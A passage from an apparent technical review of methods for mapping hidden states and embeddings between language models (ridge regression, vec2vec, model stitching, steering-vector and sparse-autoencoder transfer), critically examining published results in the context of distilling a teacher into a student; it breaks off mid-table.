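One of their experiments comes close to the student–teacher case. They ran 3,300 template-generated sentences through four models (two sizes of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Gemma 3 1B) and kept the hidden state at each sentence's last token. For each sentence in one model, they looked for the nearest description in another. Random anchors and cosines found the right sentence less than 2 per cent of the time for 11 of the 12 ordered pairs of models, and 10 per cent of the time for the other. The new method found it 82 to 96 per cent of the time.

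This shows that last-token states in language models of different families are related closely and linearly enough to identify a sentence. But the sentences came from templates, and the experiment didn't test whether one model's later layers could use the other's states.

Counting only the 300 anchors underestimates how many paired inputs the method needs. On images, accuracy levelled off at a support set of 5,000 to 10,000 shared inputs, which Svendsen and colleagues describe as roughly 5 to 15 per dimension. At a dimension of 2,560, the same ratio would require about 13,000 to 38,000 paired states, or at most 0.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number. With that many pairs, an engineer could equally well fit a map by least squares. A common description saves the most work when many models share it, but distillation usually involves one student and one teacher.

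### The vocabulary as a free set of anchors

Two language models with the same tokenizer share thousands of reference points, because each has a vector for every vocabulary item. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) uses these vectors to move states between models without running either on any text.

Their method multiplies A's state by A's vocabulary matrix to get one score per vocabulary item, then looks for the state that gives the same scores in B. In the toy example from the theory section, A's vectors for its three tokens were (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), and B's were (0,½), (−½,0) and (0,0). A's state (1,1) gives the scores 1, 1 and 0. B gives the same scores when ½y₂ = 1 and −½y₁ = 1, so its state is (−2,2), which is the correct answer. Real vocabularies have far more items than a state has entries, so in general no state in B matches the scores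 exactly, and the method can only find the best fit.

The scores would match exactly only at the last layer, and only if the models gave identical outputs. Dar and colleagues extend the idea to other layers by arguing that each layer adds to the same running sum, so all layers use roughly the same coordinates. Their derivation omits normalization and constant terms and assumes the final step from states to scores is linear, which is true of the GPT family but not of BERT.

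In one experiment, researchers transferred what a model had learned from classifying film reviews as positive or negative to another model that had only had general pretraining. In 30 per cent of cases, the resulting model classified reviews with 70 per cent accuracy without any further training. Guessing between two equally common classes would give 50 per cent. This is some evidence that the two models' coordinates correspond, but the method does not transfer skills reliably.

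The owner of a closed teacher does not publish its vocabulary matrix, and the teacher's tokenizer may differ from the student's. An outsider who received last-layer states and complete logits could estimate the matrix, but it would be simpler to fit a map to the paired states they would then have.

### Translating with no shared inputs

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, use no shared inputs to map between text encoders, which are models that turn a whole text into a single vector for use in search. They suppose that an attacker has a leaked database of vectors from an unknown encoder. The attacker can't query that encoder and knows only that the documents are, say, English text. The goal is to translate the vectors into the space of an encoder the attacker has.

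Without paired examples, a map can only be found by matching the shapes of the two clouds of points. Suppose someone has A's three states and B's three states but doesn't know which belong together. The map from the first section, which sends (x, y) to (−2y, 2x), takes A's cloud exactly onto B's. So does the map that sends (x, y) to (−2x, 2y), but it wrongly swaps the first two inputs. A fourth input with the state (3,0) in A and (0,6) in B would rule out the wrong map, which sends (3,0) to (−6,0), where B has no state. Unpaired translation therefore depends on the data being irregular enough that only one map fits.

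Their method, vec2vec, gives each encoder an input adapter and an output adapter, small networks that lead into and out of a shared latent space. Another network in the middle serves both encoders. To translate from encoder 1 to encoder 2, a vector passes through the input adapter for 1, the shared network and the output adapter for 2. Four kinds of loss train all of these together:

- The adversarial loss uses extra networks, the discriminators, which learn to tell translated vectors from genuine ones. The translator trains to defeat them, both in the shared space and in the target space.
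- The reconstruction loss requires a vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own encoder's space to come back unchanged.
- The cycle-consistency loss requires the same of a vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back.
- The vector space preservation loss keeps the dot products between pairs of texts the same after translation.

In the toy example, the right map and the wrong one would both satisfy the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses perfectly. In an experiment on one pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues removed individual losses, and each time the share of correct matches fell from 91 per cent to zero.

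The training data were two separate sets of a million 64-token passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, one set for each encoder. The test used 65,536 other texts in batches of 8,192. Top-1 accuracy is the share of texts whose translated vector is closer to the correct target vector than to any other in the batch.

The comparison method, optimal transport, matches two sets of points to minimize the total mismatch. Its task was easier because both sets came from the same texts.

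| Translation | vec2vec, cosine | vec2vec, top-1 | Optimal transport, cosine | Optimal transport, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 0.70 | 0% |
| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 0.85 | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.83 | 0% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 0.70 | 0% |
| GTE to Stella | 0.89 | 100% | 0.71 | 100% |

The last row does not test unpaired translation, because GTE and Stella both build on BERT and their vectors matched 100 per cent of the time even without translation. The other rows compare encoders built on different language models, whose untranslated vectors matched 0 per cent of the time, so the results there are impressive.

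The GTR to E5 row also shows that average cosine is a poor guide to retrieval in such spaces. Both methods reach 0.83, but one finds the right text for 84 per cent of the passages and the other for none. If all of an encoder's vectors point in roughly the same direction, even their average has a high cosine with each of them.

Performance fell on text unlike the training data. On medical records, top-1 accuracy between encoders built on different base models ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Translating into CLIP, an encoder trained on images as well as text, succeeded for at most 35 per cent of texts.

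The method also needs a lot of data. For one pair, reducing one side from a million vectors to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent, and reducing it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1 per cent. The method needs more vectors than the support set of Svendsen and colleagues contains, although they don't have to be paired.

Training is also unstable and slow. Of 15 runs from different random starting points, 14 reached 80 per cent accuracy for two related encoders, but only 3 did for two unrelated ones. For the main results, Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. Someone without paired data would have to choose the best run some other way, such as by its training losses.

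Most full runs took one to seven days on a GPU, but the run with a Qwen embedding model, whose vectors have 2,560 entries, took 20 days. Unpaired translation thus removes the need for paired examples, but fitting takes days of training instead of solving a single least-squares problem. The experiments removed losses but kept the nonlinear networks, so they don't show whether a single matrix trained the same way would have been enough.

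### From text vectors to hidden states

Jha and colleagues propose a strong version of the platonic hypothesis, in which networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data converge to a common space, and one can learn to translate between them without paired examples. Their encoders are a favourable case because they typically learn to place related texts close together, much like the networks in the idealized derivation by Huh and colleagues, which predicts equal tables of dot products. Next-token prediction does not directly reward placing similar texts close together in the middle layers. A student and a teacher are both trained on next-token prediction, but a deployed teacher has usually had further training of a different kind.

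Most of these experiments also use one vector to summarize a whole text, whereas a single token's hidden state may depend mainly on the current word and what is likely to follow it.

Finding the right text is also a coarse test, because picking one out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits of information. In the Granite to GTR case, the translation found the right text 99 times out of 100, but its cosine of 0.80 means that roughly 36 per cent (1 − 0.80²) of the target vector's squared length is missing even after the best rescaling. Optimal transport matched no texts and had a cosine of 0.70, so it missed about 51 per cent. The translation therefore removed less than a third of the error that optimal transport left. As a training target for a student, such a vector would be inaccurate in most of the details that distinguish a strong teacher.

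An engineer who can send text to a teacher and receive its hidden states rarely needs unpaired translation, because running the student on the same text produces the pairs. Unpaired methods would matter more if a teacher's states leaked without the texts that produced them. They might also help where different tokenizers make it hard to pair states token by token, since they compare whole sets of states without matching individual tokens. That would require the method to work on token-level states from the middle of a language model, which is harder than the setting in which only 3 of 15 runs succeeded.

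## Linear maps fitted between language models' hidden states

Once an engineer can run both models on the same text, finding a map between their hidden states is an ordinary regression problem that takes little compute. Matching each of the student's states to one of the teacher's is harder, because tokenizers split text in different places and models differ in their number of layers.

### Ridge regression

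Take n paired states. Write the student's states as the rows of a table H with d columns, and the teacher's states for the same inputs as the rows of a table T with D columns, after subtracting each model's average state. Ridge regression finds the d × D matrix W that minimizes

‖HW − T‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where the double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term is the total squared residual. The second penalizes large entries in W, with a weight λ that the engineer chooses. A formula gives the minimum directly:

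W = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹ HᵀT.

An affine map translates a new student state by subtracting the student's average, multiplying by W and adding the teacher's average.

With λ = 0 this is plain least squares, which recovers the map that sends (x, y) to (−2y, 2x) from the three pairs in the first toy example (without subtracting averages). With λ = 1 the fitted map sends (1, 1) to (−1.5, 1.5) instead of (−2, 2), because the penalty shrinks W. Engineers accept some shrinkage when the student's states hardly vary in some directions, or when there are fewer pairs than dimensions, because without the penalty W would contain huge entries that fit only noise.

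The formula works for any vectors. *Vision Wormhole* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to let four families of vision-language models exchange messages as vectors. Every message passes through the space of one reference model, so N models need 2(N − 1) maps instead of N(N − 1). But the maps connect vectors from encoders trained for this purpose, not raw hidden states, so the system's success is weak evidence of how closely the raw states correspond.

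### How many pairs the fit needs

Hidden dimensions of d = 4,096 for the student and D = 8,192 for the teacher are typical of models with about 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A linear map between them has d·D weights plus D numbers for the shift, or about 34 million in total. Fitting it to n = 100,000 paired tokens takes about 5 trillion multiply-adds, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. Computing HᵀH takes n·d², or 1.7 trillion, computing HᵀT takes n·d·D, or 3.4 trillion, and solving for W takes less than 0.2 trillion. Running the two models on the same tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, takes about 1,500 times as much computation as fitting the map.

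The accuracy of the fit depends on the number of pairs. Suppose the teacher's state is a linear function of the student's plus noise, meaning whatever no linear map from the student's state could predict. If the student's states are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, the expected squared error of plain least squares on new inputs is

noise × (1 + d / (n − d − 1)).

The second term is the excess error from fitting on a finite sample. For d = 4,096 and n = 100,000 it is 4,096/95,903, or about 4 per cent of the noise. It would be 69 per cent with 10,000 pairs and 1 per cent with about 400,000. The teacher's dimension does not appear in this term, so a larger teacher requires more computation but not more text.

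However, tokens from the same text are not independent. They share a topic, a style and much of their preceding text, so their states are similar, and the map's errors on them probably are too. Errors in the same direction do not cancel when the fit averages over them. A rough statistical rule is to multiply the excess by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tokens per text and ρ is the correlation between the states of two tokens in the same text times the correlation between their errors. If both correlations are 0.1, then ρ = 0.01. With 100 texts of 1,000 tokens, the multiplier is 11 and the excess rises from 4 to 47 per cent. With 1,000 texts of 100 tokens, the excess is only about 9 per cent. When a closed teacher's owner charges by the token, many short texts should therefore give a better fit for the same money than a few long ones.

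Real states also vary much more in some directions than in others. This helps because ridge regression suppresses the directions with little variation, making the effective number of dimensions smaller than the d in the formula.

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted a linear map from the last hidden states of Olmo-3-7B to those of Llama-3-8B, using between 100 and 6,000 examples. The test loss fell quickly up to 1,000 examples and then stayed at about 0.86 to 0.87, so they used 4,000 in their other experiments. Each example appears to be a whole prompt. In a related experiment, 4,000 exam questions gave 1.55 million token pairs, or about 390 per question. At that rate, for a source of dimension 4,096, the formula predicts an excess error of 12 per cent at 100 examples and 1 per cent at 1,000, which agrees with the plateau.

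Their training loss rose from 1.41 at 1,000 examples to 1.54 at 6,000. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to overfitting, but overfitting would make the training loss lower than the test loss, and here it is higher. The training and test losses probably come from texts of different difficulty or use different scales. Either way, the flat test curve suggests that more data would not reduce the remaining residual.

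### Pairing states across tokenizers

When the tokenizers differ, Gorbett and Jana pair hidden states by the character at which each token ends. They match each token in one model to the token in the other that ends at the same character or, if there is none, to the next token that ends after it.

In the earlier example of "unbelievable", the student's three tokens might end at characters 2, 8 and 12, and the teacher's two at 4 and 12. The student's first state pairs with the teacher's first, and its other two states both pair with the teacher's second. The paired states cover the same text only in the last pair. In the first two pairs, the teacher has processed two and four more characters than the student, so the map has to predict a state that depends on text the student has not processed. This adds noise that more data cannot remove. Dropping such pairs avoids the noise but requires more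 text.

### One model's states, another model's output matrix

Gorbett and Jana tested their maps by building hybrid models. They ran the source model in full, converted its last hidden state with the map, and computed the logits with the target model's output matrix, the only part of the target they used.

The table shows accuracy on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Each model's own score is in brackets.

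| Source model | Target's output matrix | Hybrid's score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (70) | Llama3-8B (58) | 68 |
| Llama3-8B (58) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (70) | Llama3.2-1B (42) | 69 |
| Llama3.2-1B (42) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 28 |
| Llama3-8B (58) | Llama3.2-1B (42) | 58 |
| Llama3.2-1B (42) | Llama3-8B (58) | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (70) | Gemma3-270M (22) | 68 |
| Gemma3-270M (22) | Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 21 |
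| Llama3-8B (58) | Gemma3-270M (22) | 49 |
| Gemma3-270M (22) | Llama3-8B (58) | 20 |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that mapping from a stronger to a weaker model works much better than the reverse, and that the source model is the limiting factor. In the table, a hybrid generally scores about as well as its source or somewhat worse. Qwen2.5-7B still scores 68 through the output matrix of Gemma3-270M, which scores no better than guessing on its own. The map has probably learned which direction in each space raises the probability of each token, and it could learn that from almost any text.

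The size of the asymmetry is uncertain. With 100 questions, a score near 60 has a standard error of about 5 points. When Gorbett and Jana repeated the Qwen–Llama comparison as part of another experiment, the two directions scored 70 and 58 instead of 68 and 48. Those are exactly the source models' own scores, so in that run neither direction lost anything. In distillation, the projector maps from the weaker model to the stronger one, so the hybrids suggest the student would still score like the student. (A later section explains why a map adds no capability.)

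Choosing a letter is an easy test for a hybrid. Gorbett and Jana also tested hybrids on longer answers, where errors can accumulate because each token becomes input for the next. The hybrids answered 100 Alpaca instructions in up to 128 tokens each. The tests covered 34 pairs of models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and two language models rated the answers from 1 to 10.

The affine map preserves enough for hybrids to produce fluent text, but they lose a good deal of quality. The successful hybrids scored 3.9 to 4.7, while large models on their own scored about 6.5 to 7.1. By this measure, a hybrid of two good 7-billion-parameter models writes about as well as Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters and scored 4.0. Humans rated a subset on a five-point scale, giving good hybrids 3.0, strong single models 4.5 and weak ones 2.5. In one sample, a hybrid answering a question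 about dogs repeats that their sense of smell is "highly specialized" until it runs out of tokens.

### Tokenizers or target models

Most of the variation in hybrids' text quality appears to depend on the tokenizers. For each pair of models, Gorbett and Jana computed the share of positions at which the two tokenizers produce the same token from the same text. Across 23 pairs in which both models had at least 4 billion parameters, the quality of the hybrid's answers correlated at 0.898 with this share and at 0.822 with the overlap between the two vocabularies.

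The correlation does not establish that tokenizers cause the difference. Of the 23 pairs, the study reports 18 individually. The 11 successful pairs have match rates of at least 0.64. Six of the seven failures have match rates of at most 0.24, but the seventh has 0.67. In that case, Qwen2.5-14B scored 1.9 through Mistral-Nemo's output matrix, while Mistral-Nemo scored 4.1 through Qwen2.5-14B's. Both directions involve the same two tokenizers, so something else must account for the difference between these scores.

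All seven failures have Gemma 3, Mistral-7B or Mistral-Nemo as the target, and none of the successes do. The match rate may therefore partly be a proxy for whatever makes these targets' states hard to predict with a linear map. Pairs with similar tokenizers and difficult targets, or dissimilar tokenizers and easy targets, would help separate the two effects, but there is only one such pair among the larger models.

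Small source models failed even with identical tokenizers. Llama3.2-1B scored 1.8 through the output matrix of Llama3-8B. Gemma3-270M scored 3.4 with its own output matrix and about 1.0 through those of larger Gemma models. Gorbett and Jana attribute the failures to the small models' limited representational capacity, but that cannot fully explain why Gemma3-270M scored higher with its own matrix. The drop may occur because the fit minimizes errors in the target's states, not in its predictions, and so loses small distinctions between tokens that the small model's own matrix uses.

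### Closed embedding services

Some closed models are embedding services, which return one vector per text. Gorbett and Jana compared services from companies including OpenAI, Cohere and Google. CKA between the models ranged from 0.595 to 0.881 on the same 2,000 held-out texts. By the chance formula in the section on similarity scores, two unrelated models with effective dimensions of 200 would score about 0.10 on that many texts. The similarity is therefore well above chance, though CKA may reflect only the few largest directions of variation.

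A linear classifier trained on one model's vectors was also tested on another model's vectors after an affine map. On news topics, a classifier trained on Google's vectors scored 92.6 per cent on those vectors and 91.6 per cent on mapped OpenAI vectors. The drop was larger on a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where a classifier trained on vectors from E5-Mistral, an open embedding model, scored 87.9 per cent on those vectors and 78.5 per cent on mapped vectors from a Qwen embedding model.

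The text used to fit the map mattered more than these results suggest, because the maps above were fitted on the same dataset as the classifier. When Gorbett and Jana fitted the map on general text (Wikipedia and film reviews), accuracy on news topics was 71 to 86 per cent, compared with 92 to 93 for classifiers trained on the target's full data. On question types it was 58 to 66 per cent, compared with 95 to 97, and on encyclopedia topics it was 54 to 80, compared with 99. Adding 128 examples from the task raised accuracy on encyclopedia topics to between 94 and 97 per cent.

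They take this as evidence that the relation between two models is largely independent of the task. The results for question types and encyclopedia topics support a weaker claim, that a map fitted on general text captures part of the relation. An engineer who wants the teacher's states on medical questions, for example, should include medical questions in the pairs used to fit the map.

### Which layer corresponds to which

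Matching middle layers also requires deciding which layers to pair. Two conventions are relative depth, which pairs layers at the same fraction of the way through each model, and terminal alignment, which pairs layers the same number of layers from the output. If the student has 16 layers and the teacher 32, relative depth pairs the teacher's layer 20 with the student's layer 10, while terminal alignment pairs it with the student's layer 4.

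A student with 32 layers and a teacher with 80 have 2,560 pairs of layers. Trying them all is feasible, because with the dimensions and sample size of the earlier estimate, fitting a map for every pair takes about as much computation as running the two models on the text. The larger obstacle is that a layer may have no single counterpart in the other model, because one model may spread over several layers what the other does in one.

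Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, train a network to choose which source layers to map to each target layer. For each input and target layer, the network gives every source layer a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For example, it might give 0.2 to source layer 9, 0.5 to layer 10 and 0.3 to layer 11. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the source states by a matrix that all layers share. A small nonlinear network corrects the result, so the complete map is not linear.

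The experiment used seven open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which form 42 ordered pairs. The training data were the hidden states at the last token of each of about 1,000 prompts. Using only the last token avoids the problem of mismatched tokenizers, because both models have processed the whole prompt by then. The evaluation measured how often, on 300 new prompts, the target model's state nearest to the translated state came from the same prompt.

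| Method | Equal depth | Deeper source | Shallower source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate linear regressions, relative depth | 54% | 62% | 63% |
| Shared map, relative depth | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| Shared map, learned layer weights | 83% | 85% | 81% |

Guessing would be right 0.3 per cent of the time. The learned weights lie mostly near the diagonal, so each target layer draws on a band of neighbouring source layers at a similar depth. The advantage over matching layers by relative depth was largest between models of different families.

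Based on the formula for excess error, the separate regressions were probably weak because each had fewer pairs than dimensions (all seven models have more than 1,000). A shared matrix can be fitted to pairs from every layer, which gives it many more pairs, although states from neighbouring layers are strongly correlated.

Sudakov and colleagues also report that accuracy fell when they restricted each target layer to the few source layers it weighted most. They appear to have cut down a network trained on all layers without retraining it, which would favour the full version. The comparison with relative depth is fairer because that method trained with one source layer from the start, and the full version still scores 9 to 12 points higher.

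In the experiments of Sudakov and colleagues, pairs that included Gemma 2 2B did worse than the others. Their last-token states were correctly paired whatever the tokenizer, so at least some of Gemma's difficulty may be unrelated to how it splits text. This is also relevant to the hybrids of Gorbett and Jana.

The maps translate only the last token of a prompt, and other positions may need different layer weights.

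### A large residual and the right sentence

A linear map can leave a very large residual and still find the right match. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared language models each trained on a single language. Their main experiments used Goldfish models for nine languages, which share an architecture (12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states) but have separate vocabularies and training texts. For each pair of languages, they collected about 5,000 sentences with translations, represented each sentence as a weighted average of its tokens' hidden states, and fitted maps on 80 per cent of the sentences.

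One of the maps, W, was orthogonal (WᵀW = I), so it preserved all lengths and angles. The best such map comes from factoring HᵀT into a rotation U, a stretch Σ and another rotation Vᵀ, then discarding the stretch, which gives W = UVᵀ. An orthogonal map requires spaces of equal dimension, but a smaller student's states could be padded with zeros. The evaluation measured how often a mapped vector was closest, by angle, to the vector of the correct translation among the test sentences. The results are for the last layer.

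| Map | Right sentence found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.258 |
| Orthogonal | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Affine, with ridge penalty | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small nonlinear network | 80.9% | 0.456 |

The affine map has a smaller error than the orthogonal map but finds the right sentence less often. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the search depends on angles, which an orthogonal map preserves but an affine map distorts to reduce the error. Sampling error probably contributes too. With 4,000 pairs and 768 dimensions, an affine fit's excess error is about 24 per cent of the noise, and an orthogonal map has about half as many parameters to estimate.

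The contrast between accurate retrieval and a large residual is sharper in the middle of the network. Sentence retrieval worked best at layers 6 to 8, where the orthogonal map matched English sentences to their French, Russian and Chinese translations about 98 per cent of the time, and to their Arabic translations 92 per cent. Yet the residual at layer 8 was 0.79 to 0.93 times as long as the target's states, so the squared error was 62 to 86 per cent of the target's total squared length.

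The two findings are compatible because a search only has to tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Let y be the correct target vector, y′ a wrong one, and y + e the translated vector, where e is the error. The translated vector is closer to y than to y′ if

‖e‖² < ‖y + e − y′‖².

Expanding the right-hand side, ‖e‖² cancels, which leaves

e·(y′ − y) < ½‖y′ − y‖².

The length of the error has dropped out. What remains is how far the error points from the right answer towards the wrong one.

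Suppose y and y′ have length 1 and are perpendicular, so the distance between them is 1.41. The error causes a mistake only if its component towards y′ exceeds half of that, 0.71. An error of length 0.9 that spreads evenly over 200 directions has a typical component of 0.9/√200, or 0.06, along any one of them, so mistakes are very unlikely. An error of the same length that points straight at y′ would cause one. (Searching by angle changes the details but not the reasoning.)

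The measurements fit this account. Zhou and colleagues estimated that, at layer 8, the targets' states effectively occupied 43 to 67 of the 768 directions and the residual occupied 147 to 246. Between 88 and 93 per cent of the residual's squared length lay outside the target's 10 most variable directions.

They conclude that the residual may be functionally irrelevant because it lies in directions the target model does not use. This is the weakest step in their argument, since Csiszárik and colleagues found with image networks that the directions with the most variance are not necessarily those with the most useful information. The error also contains more structure than they acknowledge, since at the last layer an affine map removed about a third of the error that the orthogonal map left. In any case, a vector with an error of 62 to 86 per cent would be a poor training target for a student.

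Averaging hidden states over a sentence also makes the models look more alike. On one set of translations, the last-layer CKA between two languages averaged 0.72 for sentence averages and 0.38 for individual words paired with their translations. With the pairings shuffled, these fell to 0.15 and 0.03. But a student and teacher that process the same text in the same language should agree more closely on individual words than an English and a Chinese model do.

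### Whether middle layers correspond

Gorbett and Jana reach the opposite conclusion about middle layers. They fitted maps between the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B and passed the translated states to the target's output matrix. At a quarter, half and three quarters of the models' depth, MMLU accuracy was zero in both directions, and the output consisted of fragments of rare words. One block before the end, Qwen's translated states scored 67 per cent with Llama's output matrix, but Llama's scored zero with Qwen's. Both directions worked only at the last block. They conclude that linear compatibility arises in the final one or two layers and concerns only the models' output.

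The test cannot support that conclusion, because it apparently skips the target's remaining layers. An output matrix is trained on last-layer states. Sending Llama's own layer-16 states straight to its output matrix might well give a wrong answer even without a map, because 16 layers of computation would be missing. Gorbett and Jana do not report this control. Skipping layers may also explain the difference in direction one block before the end, if Qwen's last block changes its states more than Llama's does.

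They also report a residual of about 10⁻¹² at every depth and infer that the maps fitted the training pairs perfectly. With 1.55 million pairs and about 4,000 dimensions, a perfect fit would require the two models' states to be exactly linearly related, which their test losses contradict. The residual probably measures how accurately the computer solved the equations for W, not how well the maps fit.

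Other experiments do run the later layers on the mapped states. Zhou and colleagues gave an English model a prompt about the capital of one country and a German model a prompt about another. They replaced the German model's state at the country's name with the rotated English state, from a chosen layer up to the last. In 85 per cent of cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the capital of the English prompt's country. The German model's own state for that country had this effect in 98 per cent of cases, and a random state in about 50 per cent. Across five target languages, the rotated states had this effect in 66 to 85 per cent of cases.

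This is evidence that a rotation fitted at middle and late layers carries usable content, since the map was originally meant only to match sentence averages. But the measure is lenient, because it counts any rise in the probability of the new answer, even if the old answer is still more likely, and checks only the first token of the answer.

These models share one design, which might explain why their middle layers agree. Zhou and colleagues partly checked this by comparing the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, another English model of the same dimension and depth but with a different tokenizer and training data. CKA was high at the first and last layers and lower in between, but above the shuffled baseline at every layer. Sudakov and colleagues' results also suggest that agreement does not depend entirely on a shared design. Their maps cover every layer of models from different families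 and usually identify the right prompt, though picking one prompt out of 300 is again a coarse test.

Linear maps also have limited success within model families. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), affine maps connect the middle layers of smaller and larger models, and the target's later layers run as usual, but the stitched model does not recover the larger model's full performance. The gap is presumably at least as large between a student and a teacher from another family. A direct test would translate every token's state at a middle layer, run the target's remaining layers on the result, and compare the next-token loss with the target's own.

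## Transferring features and steering directions between language models

Transferring an intervention between models tests a map more strictly than reconstructing hidden states does. Researchers find a change to the source model's hidden states that alters its behaviour in a known way, such as making it answer in German. They pass the change through the map, apply it to the target model and run the target's remaining layers. The transfer succeeds only if the target also answers in German. If a map reproduces the largest directions of variation but distorts the one for German, its reconstruction error would still be small, but the target would keep answering in English.

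A map can pass this test and still lose much of each state, because it only has to preserve one direction, and the researcher can usually choose how strongly to steer along it.

### Steering vectors, probes and sparse autoencoders

A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's hidden states while it generates text. They usually build one by running the model on texts with and without the desired property, then subtracting one group's average hidden state from the other's to get the mean difference.

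A probe is a vector whose dot product with a hidden state gives a score, for example for whether a statement is true. Computing this score does not change the hidden state.

A sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state h into a few recognizable parts, called features:

f = σ(hW_e + b_e), ĥ = fW_d + b_d.

The vector f holds the strengths of thousands of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token. Each row of W_d is the direction of one feature, and ĥ is the rebuilt state. One feature might respond to the last comma in a list, another to mentions of food.

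Steering vectors and probes go through a map differently. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, derive a rule for each. Let h_B ≈ Mh_A + b be the map from model A to model B, and let h_A ≈ Nh_B + c be the separately fitted reverse map. Adding δ to A's state changes the mapped state by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (Mh_A + b) = Mδ,

so a steering vector goes through the forward map without the shift b. For a probe w,

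w·h_A ≈ w·(Nh_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + constant,

so a probe goes through the transpose of the reverse map.

Suppose B stores (x, x + y) where A stores (x, y). Raising x by 1 while keeping y fixed means adding (1,0) in A and (1,1) in B, because both of B's entries contain x. The probe that reads x is (1,0) in both models. Using (1,1) as the probe in B would read 2x + y, and steering B with (1,0) would raise x but lower y by the same amount. If B were only a rotated copy of A, the probe and the steering direction for x would be the same in B.

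### Running a larger model on a smaller model's states

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, the study of stitched models mentioned at the end of the previous section, fitted two affine maps together for each pair of models. U goes up from a smaller model A to a larger model B of the same family, and D goes down from B to A. The maps minimize

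‖U(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖D(h_B) − h_A‖² + α‖D(U(h_A)) − h_A‖² + α‖U(D(h_B)) − h_B‖².

The first two terms are the usual residuals. The last two are an inversion penalty, which is small when each map undoes the other. After trying several values, Chen and colleagues set α to 1. They fitted the maps on web text and paired each chosen layer of the smaller model with the layer of the larger one whose states correlated best with its own.

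They then ran the target's remaining layers on the mapped states and measured the next-token loss. The percentages compare each result with the target's normal loss.

| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller | Larger to smaller and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
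| Gemma-2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits performance. The table supports a more negative conclusion, because no stitched model in either one-way column predicts better than the smaller model alone. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same loss. For Gemma-2, this number is about 11 for the 9B model, 12 for the 2B model, and 27 when the 9B model's later layers run on the 2B model's states.

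The last column helps explain why. Mapping the 9B model's states into the 2B model's space and back compresses them from 3,584 dimensions to 2,304 and adds 0.30 to the loss. Starting from the 2B model's own states instead adds 0.92, so the narrower space accounts for about a third of the added loss. The rest arises because the 2B model's states lack something the 9B model's later layers use, or contain it in a form the affine map doesn't extract. A better fit could help only in the second case.

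### Reusing a sparse autoencoder

Because both maps are affine, Chen and colleagues could convert a sparse autoencoder trained on A into one for B by multiplying matrices. The new autoencoder maps B's state down to A's space, applies the original autoencoder and maps the result back up. Its encoder is P_D W_e and its decoder is W_d P_U, where P_D and P_U are the matrices of the down and up maps.

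Without further training, the transferred autoencoders were much worse than the originals. The share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia, from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2, and from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma. This is partly because all the feature directions lie in a subspace no larger than A's dimension, so in Gemma-2 9B the autoencoder cannot represent variation along at least 1,280 of the 3,584 dimensions.

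Transferred autoencoders are more useful as a starting point for training. An autoencoder for Pythia-160M reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation when it started from a transferred one. Fitting the maps used for the transfer took about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, roughly 1 per cent of the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a full training run.

This estimate assumes that the states are already on disk and that the smaller model's autoencoder is already trained. Training that autoencoder took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than the transfer saved, so the method reduces total computation only for someone who already has the smaller autoencoder or wants autoencoders for both models.

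Chen and colleagues also examined which features transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, so that a list of fruit might become a list of pets. They classed features that responded to every version as structural and the rest as semantic. In GPT-2 the structural features transferred fairly consistently, while the semantic ones mostly transferred either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model uses its extra dimensions mainly for more specific meanings. If so, a map from the student would tend to miss the specific knowledge that makes the teacher worth copying.

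### Steering within one family

Chen and colleagues built a steering vector for each of 20 European languages from the difference between Gemma-2's average states on that language and on English. They added the vectors while the model answered 163 English prompts that didn't mention a language. The table gives the percentage of replies in the intended language for seven of the 20. Without steering, it was at most 1 per cent.

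| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
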